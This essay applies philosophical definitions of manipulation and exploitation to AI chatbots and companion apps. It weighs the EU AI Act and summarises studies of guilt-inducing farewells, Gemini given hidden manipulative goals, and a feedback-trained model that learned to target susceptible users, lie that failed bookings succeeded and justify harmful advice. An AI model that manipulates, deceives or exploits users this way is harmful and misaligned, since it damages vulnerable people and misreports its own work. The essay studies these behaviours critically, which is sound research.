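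Noggle's own account, first published in 1996, defines manipulation as a kind of trickery that can affect desires and emotions as well as beliefs. In the precise version given by Werner (2024) in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, A manipulates R if and only if A intentionally influences R's attitudes so that they conform less closely than they otherwise would to what A considers ideal for R. Iago fits this definition because he makes Othello feel a jealousy that Iago knows is unfounded. The account also makes manipulation resemble lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false, whether or not it is.

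Relying on the influencer's own beliefs leads to strange results. Werner imagines Egon, who thinks other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon lies, flatters and plays on people's emotions, but he never moves anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, so on this account he never manipulates anyone. Nagging is also a problem, because a child who nags for a phone tricks nobody. Noggle has since proposed that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, which include false beliefs, misplaced emotions and giving in against one's better judgment.

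Michael Klenk's account is about what manipulators fail to care about. In Klenk's original version, an influencer acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. they want another person to do, think or feel something, and use some method to bring this about; and
2. they disregard whether the method shows the person any reasons that may exist for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Janice's father meets both conditions if he would have said the same thing whether or not it gave her a reason to stay at home. Klenk first called this carelessness, but now calls it indifference, since manipulators often plan carefully. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk applies the idea to Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks sound arguments will win the election. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating the voters, because she would switch to whatever worked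 better.

### Why some definitions let machines off

A definition that requires intent can still cover a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write messages from an imaginary child in distress, because the fraudster intends to mislead. It is harder to apply when nobody chose the method. Klenk takes an example from the designer Harry Brignull. Some A/B testing software shows different versions of a page to different customers and automatically installs the one that performs best. The winner may be a well-known trick for trapping customers, even though the person who started the test only wanted an effective page. Under Noggle's original account, whether influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer considered ideal for the customer, but the software has no beliefs about what is ideal.

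The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible responses. We could say that manipulation never requires intent, or that it always does, so machines can't manipulate. We could say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. We could also blame a designer who took too little care to prevent manipulation, even if they never wanted it.

There are reasons to relax the requirement of intent even for people. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by wanting a result and being reckless about how they get it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to.

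Klenk's first account of manipulation would also have excluded machines, if wanting something requires a mind. His later account requires only that the influence have a function. Influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons to the person doesn't explain the choice of method. We can ask why a system used one method and not another without supposing that it has a mind. If the A/B software installed a page because fewer customers cancelled after seeing it, that is the whole explanation, and the customers' reasons play no part in it.

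### Three cases

Whether a system's behavior counts as manipulation depends heavily on the definition. For example, a companion app might plead with a departing user because its training rewarded longer conversations, although nobody wanted users to feel guilty.

In the second case, a company lets software test two versions of its cancellation page. One has a single button, while the other makes customers click through six screens. Fewer customers cancel with the six-screen version, so the software installs it, and nobody at the company looks at the result.

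In the third case, a user asks a chatbot which mattress to buy. Everything the chatbot says is true, but a mattress manufacturer has secretly paid for the service and told the chatbot to mention only facts that favour the manufacturer's mattress.

| Definition | Guilt after a goodbye | Automated A/B test | True facts from a hidden sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, the plea is open | No, customers notice the extra screens | Yes |
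| Bypassing reason | Yes, it works through guilt | No, customers decide whether cancelling is worth the effort | No, the user weighs true facts |
| List of alternatives | Yes, as bypassing reason and as pressure | Yes, as pressure | Yes, as trickery |
| Trickery | No, nobody meant to mislead the user | No, nobody meant to mislead the customer | Yes, the sponsor wants the advice to seem impartial |
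| Indifference | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The plea is open, but the user may not know that the app learned to plead because pleading keeps people talking. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation by chatbots, separates a stated intent such as helping from a hidden one such as retaining a customer. If a hidden commercial motive is enough, and if the company's pursuit of longer conversations counts as intentional influence, the first verdict on hidden influence changes to yes. But knowing the motive doesn't always stop the influence. Klenk imagines a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly why they appear and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

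Under the indifference account, whether the plea in the first case is manipulative also depends on the app's history. If the model produced the same plea only because it had learned it from novels, and no part of its training had rewarded keeping users, the plea would not be aimed at keeping them. It would therefore not count as manipulative, even though the user would feel the same guilt.

The list and the indifference account classify all three cases the same way, but they differ on the picture on the cigarette packet. If a health department chose the picture because it shows what smoking does to people, the picture is not manipulative under the indifference account, even though it frightens smokers. Under the list, it would probably count as bypassing reason.

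### Whether indifference covers too much

On Klenk's account, the central argument's conclusion begins to look true by definition. The argument is about systems that use any means that works. Such a system is manipulative in Klenk's sense, even without evidence that it harmed a user, if its goal is to change what users do and nothing in it favours methods that show them reasons.

However, someone can be indifferent to showing people reasons and still have moral concern for them. Parents who distract a crying toddler from a dangerous stairway may love the child, but they choose the distraction because it works. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children and suspects that this is often permissible. Conversely, a system without moral judgment might influence people only by showing them reasons, if its developer had trained it to do so. If Anthropic has succeeded in training Claude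 to rely on evidence and argument, that training partly explains Claude's methods.

In 2021 Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most of them couldn't even grasp causes. It is harder to doubt this of language models that can list most of the considerations a philosopher would raise about a dilemma. But a model that lists reasons may not have chosen its reply in order to reveal them.

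Klenk's definition also covers much of ordinary life. It seems to include a job candidate who wears a suit to an interview to make an impression, and would wear it whether or not it indicated their ability to do the job. Yet Klenk uses the same example, which comes from Noggle, against the view that everything between persuasion and coercion is manipulation, because dressing up doesn't look manipulative. He also accepts that much selling will count as manipulation, but replies that the term should be neutral, so that calling something manipulative leaves open whether it is wrong.

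That reply preserves the definition but weakens its support for the central argument. If parents and job candidates manipulate people innocently, a system can manipulate its users without wronging them. Something else has to make the manipulation wrong, such as harm, interference with the user's own decision, or a breach of trust. The companion app at least interferes with the user's decision, because the user had already decided to leave.

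Klenk also worries that generative AI might turn out to be inherently manipulative, which would make the term useless for telling good systems from bad ones. He suggests comparing what a system did with what it would have done if its aim had been to help users see their reasons. A chatbot that gives the right time for a train would pass, because a system with that aim would give the same answer. The pleading companion would fail, because such a system would probably just say goodbye.

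This comparison is more useful than the definition, but the two sometimes give different results. The politician who uses sound arguments only to win may say exactly what an honest politician would say. She would then pass the comparison but still count as manipulative under the definition, because she would drop the arguments if they stopped working. The same is true of the hidden sponsor if its mattress is the best and the chatbot mentions just what an independent adviser would have mentioned. The comparison probably matters more to users in the short run, because it concerns what they receive. The politician's motives and a system's training incentives matter once circumstances change, because they help predict what the politician or the system will do next.

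### Describing a system without settling the definition

Carroll and colleagues describe a system along four dimensions (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) instead of relying on any one definition of manipulation, so that people who define it differently can still agree about what the system does.

An incentive exists if changing a person would increase the reward that the system receives in training. Carroll and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a path from the system's action to its reward runs through the person, the system has an incentive to influence that person. For the companion app, the path might be

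$$\text{reply} \rightarrow \text{user's guilt} \rightarrow \text{longer conversation} \rightarrow \text{reward}.$$

If the developer rewarded only correct grammar, the system could not get more reward by influencing its users. Even when influencing users would increase its reward, the system may never learn to do it. A model can also copy a plea from a novel without any such incentive.

In their sense, a system has intent if we can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about how to affect an objective. It doesn't need a mind. One sign of intent is that the system adapts when its actions have different effects. The A/B software does this in a simple way, since it would install a different page if customers reacted differently. But a companion app whose weights no longer change might keep pleading after that had stopped working, until somebody retrained it. Researchers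 still don't agree on how to measure intent, or on how much of it manipulation requires.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking users about it is not fully reliable, because they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Harm is even harder to assess. Under one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, so researchers have to estimate what the person would have done otherwise. A user who stays for another hour may lose some sleep or have a pleasant evening, and whether this left them worse off is partly a value judgment.

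Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Janice seems to be neither persuaded nor coerced, since her father offers her little reason to stay and leaves her free to go. *CogManip* (2026), a test for manipulation in long conversations with language models, cites Carroll and colleagues for a definition that includes covertness. Researchers who apply that definition strictly could exclude an open guilt trip, so the rates of manipulation they measure depend partly on the definition they choose.

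Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does by undermining someone's ability to reason, even if it fails to change their mind. Outcome harm occurs if the person changes a belief or acts in a way that is bad for them. A user who ignores the companion's plea and logs off may suffer process harm but not outcome harm.

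### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI. Paragraph 1(a) covers systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Paragraph 1(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

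Both paragraphs apply if distorting behaviour is either the system's objective or its effect, and the Act's preamble says that the provider need not have intended the harm, even though the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go further and explain that a system can fall under the ban if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback, even if nobody wanted it to. On this point the law is closer to Klenk's view than to Noggle's. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

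Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), commenting on a June 2023 draft in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed interpreting "purposefully manipulative" in terms of incentive, intent and covertness, following Carroll and colleagues, but warned that guilt trips can be manipulative without being covert. They also wanted the Act to protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour, because a system might gradually change what someone wants long before they act on it. The final text still refers only to behaviour.

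Lawmakers also narrowed the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. The draft included a person's "known or predicted personality traits", and Franklin and colleagues wanted to extend this to psychological traits in general, such as suggestibility. The final version lists neither personality nor loneliness, so paragraph 1(b) protects a lonely adult less than it protects a child, unless the loneliness is part of a wider social or economic disadvantage.

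The biggest difference between the law and the philosophical accounts is that the law requires significant harm, while none of the five definitions requires any harm. According to the Commission's guidelines, the harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and whether small harms add up. Akbulut and colleagues measure smaller effects than the Act requires, partly because causing serious harm in an experiment would be unethical and partly because small harms to many individuals may add up to a large one for society.

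Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and since August of that year companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A single guilt-inducing reply would almost certainly not break it. An app that used such replies night after night until a user stopped sleeping or seeing friends might, if an authority could show that the replies had caused this. The six-screen cancellation page would usually cost each customer too little to count as significant harm, but EU consumer law prohibits some practices that distort buying decisions, whether or not they cause significant harm.

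## How often chatbots manipulate users, and with what effect

Anyone enforcing the European ban would need evidence of what chatbots do to users and what harm follows. To gather it, researchers have trained models on simulated users, sent farewell messages to companion apps and paid people to talk to models with hidden goals. These experiments also test the third premise of the central argument, that a system without moral judgment will use any means that works unless something else stops it.

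### How a system can learn manipulation that nobody asked for

A hypothetical companion app is rewarded in training for every minute a user spends with it in the day after saying goodbye. It can answer the goodbye with a plain farewell or with a message meant to make the user feel guilty for leaving. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 98% of users spend 10 minutes with the app after a plain farewell but only 6 after a guilt message, because the message annoys them. The other 2% find the guilt message hard to resist and spend 40 minutes instead of 10.

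| What the app sends | Ordinary users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell to everyone | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10.0 minutes |
| A guilt message to everyone | 6 minutes | 40 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| A guilt message to susceptible users only | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

Sending everyone the guilt message would be a poor strategy, and training would discourage it. The app earns the most by singling out the susceptible users. Let $s$ be their share of all users, $g$ the minutes gained from each of them, $\ell$ the minutes lost when an ordinary user gets the guilt message, and $f$ the share of ordinary users whom the app mistakes for susceptible ones. If the app finds all the susceptible users, targeting changes the average by

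$$s\,g - (1-s)\,f\,\ell.$$

Without mistakes, this is positive however few users are susceptible. In this example it stays positive until $f$ reaches about 15%, so even a crude guess about who is lonely would still produce a net gain. Nearly all of the app's farewells would still be polite, so an engineer who read a random sample might notice nothing wrong.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that language models can learn this kind of targeting. They started with a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

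In separate conversations, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs; tried to book travel with a tool that failed without the user seeing; advised people who were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time; and answered political questions. Before training, it behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of the advice. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use, telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, and leaving out the risks of harmful choices.

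In those experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that only some users did. Short descriptions presented these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target susceptible users when their descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

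Williams and colleagues created the susceptible users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such advice. But they did not tell the model to treat these users differently, and it learned to do so from the ratings alone. OpenAI has also trained on such ratings, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down for the flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew. The simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried longer ones, training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm.

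Under the third premise, something else may stop a system from using harmful methods, and the researchers tried two safeguards. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data. These examples improved the model's scores on safety tests, but even when they made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to distinguish the model that targeted 2% of users from the original one.

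The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but when handling travel bookings, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users might never notice this kind of manipulation, whereas they would eventually discover that a flight didn't exist.

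Reasoning before answering didn't help much either. When the researchers let one of the trained models write out its reasoning privately first, this almost never steered it away from the harmful advice. The model usually argued that the advice was good for the user, sometimes by misreading the case. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model really reaches its answer. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a model's moral reasoning to protect users, because training that rewards bad conduct can also teach the model to justify it.

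### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues held 200 conversations with each of six companion apps already on the market. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and studied the app's reply. All 1,200 farewells came from the researchers, not ordinary users. Two people then sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment that tested five of these tactics.

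| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies | Average messages users sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 |
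| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The app carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% | Not tested |
| None (plain farewell) | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 |

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, an app for mental health and wellness, never did.

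One version of the study gives an overall manipulation rate of 37%, and another gives 43%. The lower figure averages the five apps that used the tactics. Leaving out Chai from that group gives 43%, which may explain the higher figure. Including Flourish, which did not use the tactics, would lower the average to 31%. These rates cover only conversations in which the user said goodbye, and many users leave without doing so. In a separate look at three apps, nearly a quarter of users sent a farewell message.

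Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without trying to keep them. De Freitas and colleagues cite it as evidence that an app's purpose affects its behavior, which supports the rival explanation that harm comes from the operator's aims. But Flourish is only one app, and it may differ from the others in its underlying model and its users as well as its purpose. The operator's aims alone also don't obviously explain why PolyBuzz used the tactics more than four times as often as Chai.

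It is unclear from the replies whether somebody wrote these tactics into the apps, training rewarded them, or the models picked them up from fiction. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. One reply included the stage direction "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave", which reads like role-play. A user who had chosen a possessive character might expect such a line, though it could still make leaving harder.

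### What users do after a manipulative farewell

De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of these replies on 1,161 people, who each talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. The participants then said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, after which they could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

All five tactics kept people talking longer. The most effective was the promise of "one more thing", after which people sent an average of 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 after a plain farewell. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as up to 14 times more, which counts only the increase; the ratio is nearly 16 to 1. The increase in time was proportionally smaller, from 16 seconds to 98. The plea "I exist solely for you" added about 26 seconds.

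People's questionnaires suggested that the promise of one more thing kept them talking by making them curious, and that anger led them to answer the other messages. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Neither did guilt, even for the message that seemed designed to cause it. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to play no part after such a short acquaintance, but someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may well feel guilty.

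The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one reassured the chatbot that "You have been more than enough." A company that measures success by the number of messages would count these replies as engagement, and a system trained on that measure would learn to provoke more of them.

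The participants were also saying goodbye because the researchers had told them to, and probably few had anywhere else to be. People who really need to leave might ignore the same message. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that promising one more thing worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. This suggests that appealing to curiosity can work on users who have barely got to know the chatbot, but the experiment gives no evidence about the other tactics or about relationships that last for months.

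Manipulative farewells can also drive customers away. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 for a neutral reply, 70 for the needy plea and 74 for the reply that tried to restrain the user. The promise of one more thing, the tactic that kept people longest, averaged 43, so it did not measurably increase people's stated likelihood of leaving.

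De Freitas says in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. That may be slightly too strong, since participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't seem to hold it against the company. Companies that fear losing customers might therefore replace pleading with teasing, which the experiments suggest would keep users longer.

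### Gemini 3 Pro with and without instructions to manipulate

A general-purpose model may have no goal of influencing a user in a particular direction until an operator gives it one. In a study published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro such a goal in nine experiments. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India, and considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement.

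Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards that favored one side, and gave their opinion again. One version of Gemini had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics. Another had a hidden goal but no instructions about tactics, and was not supposed to deceive anyone. Participants could then act on their opinion, for example by giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

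| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini told to manipulate | Odds ratio, told to manipulate against cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other investment | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Switched sides on the policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 |
| Donated part of their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 |
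| Gave up part of their bonus for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 |

The first three rows include only people who initially disagreed with the side that Gemini or the cards favored. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. For example, 327 people switched investments after talking to the version told to manipulate and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. After the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore 3.44.

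Gemini changed opinions about investments much more than opinions about supplements. It had less effect on what people did with their money. The differences in donations and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance. Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country doesn't reliably predict results in another.

The experiments with human participants had no honest version of Gemini for comparison, so these figures don't isolate the effect of manipulation. An honest adviser might also have changed more minds than a set of cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that discussing the investments may have helped people understand them.

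Comparing the two versions of Gemini is more informative. Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the version told to manipulate was not significantly better at changing people's minds about policy. It did better on some measures when the conversations were about investments or supplements. However, how often manipulative tactics were used did not consistently predict how well they worked.

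People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information. Gemini may have used fear and guilt when somebody was already resisting, so this doesn't prove that those appeals backfired.

The 8.8% figure is approximate, because the model used to detect manipulative tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear cases but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. It still partly supports the central argument, since Gemini sometimes used these tactics when it was given only a goal. But that goal was an explicit order to persuade, and a vaguer one, such as increasing sales, might have a different effect.

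The study also contains evidence for the rival explanation, because Gemini behaved very differently depending on the goal it received. In simulated conversations, where a language model played the participant, the rates were higher, at 64.5% when Gemini was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a goal. The rate fell to 1.9% when Gemini was told to help the participant decide.

### Tests without people, and experiments on persuasion

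Researchers can also test models without human participants. *DarkBench* (2025), by Kran and colleagues, checks models' answers to single prompts for manipulative design patterns, such as sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking. The team acknowledges that its choice of patterns and prompts may reflect its own assumptions. A test like this can compare many models cheaply, but the Gemini results suggest that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict how much it influences people. The test could also miss the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because a model that manipulates only susceptible users will look harmless if none of the prompts resemble what those users would write.

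None of these studies measures how often people encounter manipulation in everyday use of a general assistant. The farewell rates come from companion apps at the point when companies have the most reason to keep a user engaged, and the Gemini rates come from a model with a hidden goal. A better estimate would need a large sample of real conversations, which the companies hold.

Other recent experiments measure persuasion in general, including honest argument. A review by Akbulut and colleagues reports that Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of factual information in a model's messages mattered more than the model's size or whether the messages were tailored to each person. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland with relevant facts and evidence. Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) report that models can be more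 persuasive than people who are paid for success. Researchers disagree about tailoring, since Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages written for a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. If facts usually persuade best, a system whose only goal is to win an argument will often have reason to use them, but also to leave out facts that support the other side.

### Warning users during the conversation

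Lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced bills on chatbot safety in the last two years. According to Karpas, most of these bills rely on transparency measures, such as required regular reminders that the user is talking to a chatbot. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, objects that almost all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't stop them from responding emotionally. A warning might be more useful if it explained what the chatbot was doing.

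Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested such a warning. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject of their choice. The chatbot had instructions to push everyone towards a harmful belief, for example by steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with labels on the replies that used a manipulative tactic. They could click on a reply to see the relevant words, the tactic's name and the hidden aim it might serve.

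Participants with the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the harmful belief. Those who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also considered the chatbot less ethical and its advice more biased. Even so, about 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Participants more often disputed a particular claim or asked for something more specific.

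This is a large effect for a few labels, but some of it may come from the blunt notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Smith and colleagues tested all parts of the interface together, so they can't say which part worked. They also didn't test the interface with an honest chatbot, where the same notice might have made people reject good advice. Participants had only one conversation of seven to ten messages, and people who saw such labels every day might learn to ignore them.

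The biggest obstacle to using the interface in practice is that its labels came from the chatbot, which recorded its planned tactic before each reply. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately when they labelled the same 100 replies, and a language model's labels hardly matched either person's. Until there is a better detector, accurate warnings will depend on operators being willing to reveal how their own systems manipulate people.

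## Exploitation of users who are lonely, young or dependent

Even a perfect warning about manipulation would leave some users unprotected, because a company can take unfair advantage of people who know exactly what it is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a hiker lost in the desert who meets someone selling a bottle of water for $1,000. The seller hides nothing, the hiker agrees, and the hiker's life is worth far more to her than the money. Yet the seller seems to exploit her, in the usual sense of taking unfair advantage of her.

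Unlike manipulation, exploitation can be open, consensual and good for the person exploited. It also requires the exploiter to gain something, or at least to try to. Parents who distract a toddler from a stairway may manipulate the child, but they don't gain from it. Abuse doesn't require a gain either. Senior doctors who insult medical students abuse them and gain nothing, whereas a hospital that works its junior doctors long hours for low pay may be exploiting them.

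### When a deal helps someone and is still unfair

Suppose a seller would accept any price above $c$ and a buyer would pay anything up to $v$. Any price $p$ between the two leaves both better off, the seller by $p - c$ and the buyer by $v - p$. Taking most of this joint gain does not by itself make someone an exploiter. Suppose a hiker who values her life at $1 million pays about $1,000 for water she needs to survive, and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller. She gets 99.9% of the gain, so she would count as exploiting him by that standard.

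Alan Wertheimer compares the deal with a fair one instead. The fair price $p^*$ is what the goods would sell for in a competitive market where neither side lacked important information or was under undue pressure. A buyer who pays a higher price $p$ loses $p - p^*$ compared with a fair deal, even if she is better off than with no deal. John Locke similarly thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100.

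Other philosophers start from the weakness that the exploiter uses. Robert Goodin defines exploitation as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so", and argues that it violates a duty to protect the vulnerable, whatever made them vulnerable. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, he holds that a dependence can be exploited when the relationship is unequal, the weaker party needs something, only this provider can supply it, and the provider can give or withhold it at will. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, also defines exploiting people as using them by taking advantage of a vulnerability. He doesn't think this is wrong by definition, but thinks we regard it as shameful to do and degrading to suffer.

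Both approaches have trouble with ordinary trade. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, but nobody thinks this pressure makes the sale unfair. Wertheimer therefore has to say which pressures are undue. Richard Arneson raises a different problem for accounts based on vulnerability. The sandwich seller profits from the customer's hunger, and a surgeon profits from the patient's illness, but neither does wrong by charging a reasonable fee.

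### A lonely man who says his companion helps

Imagine a widower who pays $15 a month for a companion app. He knows it is a program, talks to it most evenings and says it makes him feel better. Several companies sell similar apps at about the same price.

On Wertheimer's account, the company doesn't seem to exploit him by charging $15. He buys the app because he is lonely, as people buy sandwiches because they are hungry, but he pays no more than anyone else would. He also gives the company his evenings and a great deal of private information, however, and he may not know whether it trained the app to hold his attention. If he would refuse the deal once he knew, the terms are not those of a fair market.

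A year later, he has told the companion all about his wife, and it refers to her by name. Other companies sell companions, but not this one. If the company now triples the price, it acts much like Locke's anchor seller. Goodin's conditions also fit much better than they did in the first month, when the man could have switched apps without losing anything.

Attachments like this are common enough to matter. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes a study in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research by Laestadius and colleagues, which found that users felt intense loss when changes to the company's policies or software altered their companion.

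A sandwich ends the customer's hunger, but a company that charges by the month, or earns from time spent in the app, gains most if the widower stays lonely. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that companion apps promise intimacy while ruling out a reciprocal relationship, so users become deeply attached to something that can't give them the intimacy they wanted. If the app prolongs his loneliness and the company profits from this, accounts based on vulnerability explain the wrong better than a comparison of prices. If the app leaves him less lonely, the company looks more like the surgeon.

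The widower's view that the app helps him is good evidence that he benefits, but it doesn't settle whether the company exploits him, since the hiker benefits too. Most theorists of exploitation think that selling him a companion on harsh terms can be worse than not selling him one at all, though some philosophers find this puzzling because the company had every right not to sell. But Wood warns that banning exploitative deals may leave vulnerable people with something even worse, and suggests that governments can also reduce the vulnerability itself. For the widower, that might mean paying for a lunch club instead of, or as well as, regulating the app.

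### Whether the app or the company is the exploiter

An app with no interests can't gain anything, so on the usual definition it can't exploit anyone. Training may raise its reward, but a higher reward doesn't benefit a system without interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about social institutions. They can create the conditions in which one group takes advantage of another, but it is less plausible that the institutions themselves gain. If an AI system had interests, it might be able to exploit people for its own benefit, although an AI companion's pleas to users would still mainly enrich its operator.

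Benjamin Ferguson adds a condition about the exploiter's state of mind. On his account, A exploits B if A gains unfairly from B and believes, or ought to have believed, that these gains wrong B. A negligent company can meet this condition even if its system has no beliefs and so can't. Suppose a developer trains an app to maximise minutes of use, and the app learns to single out lonely users, as a model did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Nobody at the company chose that method, but ignorance is a poor excuse once the revenue comes in and the developer could easily find out where it comes from.

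So the rival explanation, that the harm comes from operators' aims, fits exploitation better than it fits manipulation, because in exploitation the operator has to be the one who gains. The machine's lack of moral judgment still affects how the exploitation happens, since the machine may find a weakness that the operator never thought of using.

In Véliz's example of for-profit colleges, the operator knew which weaknesses it wanted to exploit. The algorithms looked for people in poor areas who had clicked on advertisements for payday loans, and for people whose searches suggested they were worried about post-traumatic stress. The colleges presented themselves as a way out of poverty. But according to the research Véliz cites, their graduates did no better on the job market than people who had never gone to college, and many had taken on heavy debts.

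This case is much easier to judge than the widower's. A fully informed student would not pay that price for a worthless diploma, so the deal fails Wertheimer's test. It also fails Goodin's, because the college uses poverty and trauma to make the sale. The student ends up worse off than with no deal at all. The algorithm found such people cheaply and in large numbers, without the embarrassment a recruiter might feel about repeatedly calling a traumatised veteran. Véliz points out that people wronged in this way would seek compensation from whoever designed and ran the algorithm, not from the algorithm itself.

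### Whether companions relieve loneliness or prolong it

Research on companions partly supports both the widower and his critics. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when users felt heard. It also describes research on longer use, in which people turned to companions out of loneliness and then became more disconnected from the people around them.

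*Irresponsible Counselors* reports that Liu and colleagues identified a group of users they call "satisfied dependents", who are less lonely than other users but show more signs of problematic use. In a survey that measured only loneliness, these people would look like successes.

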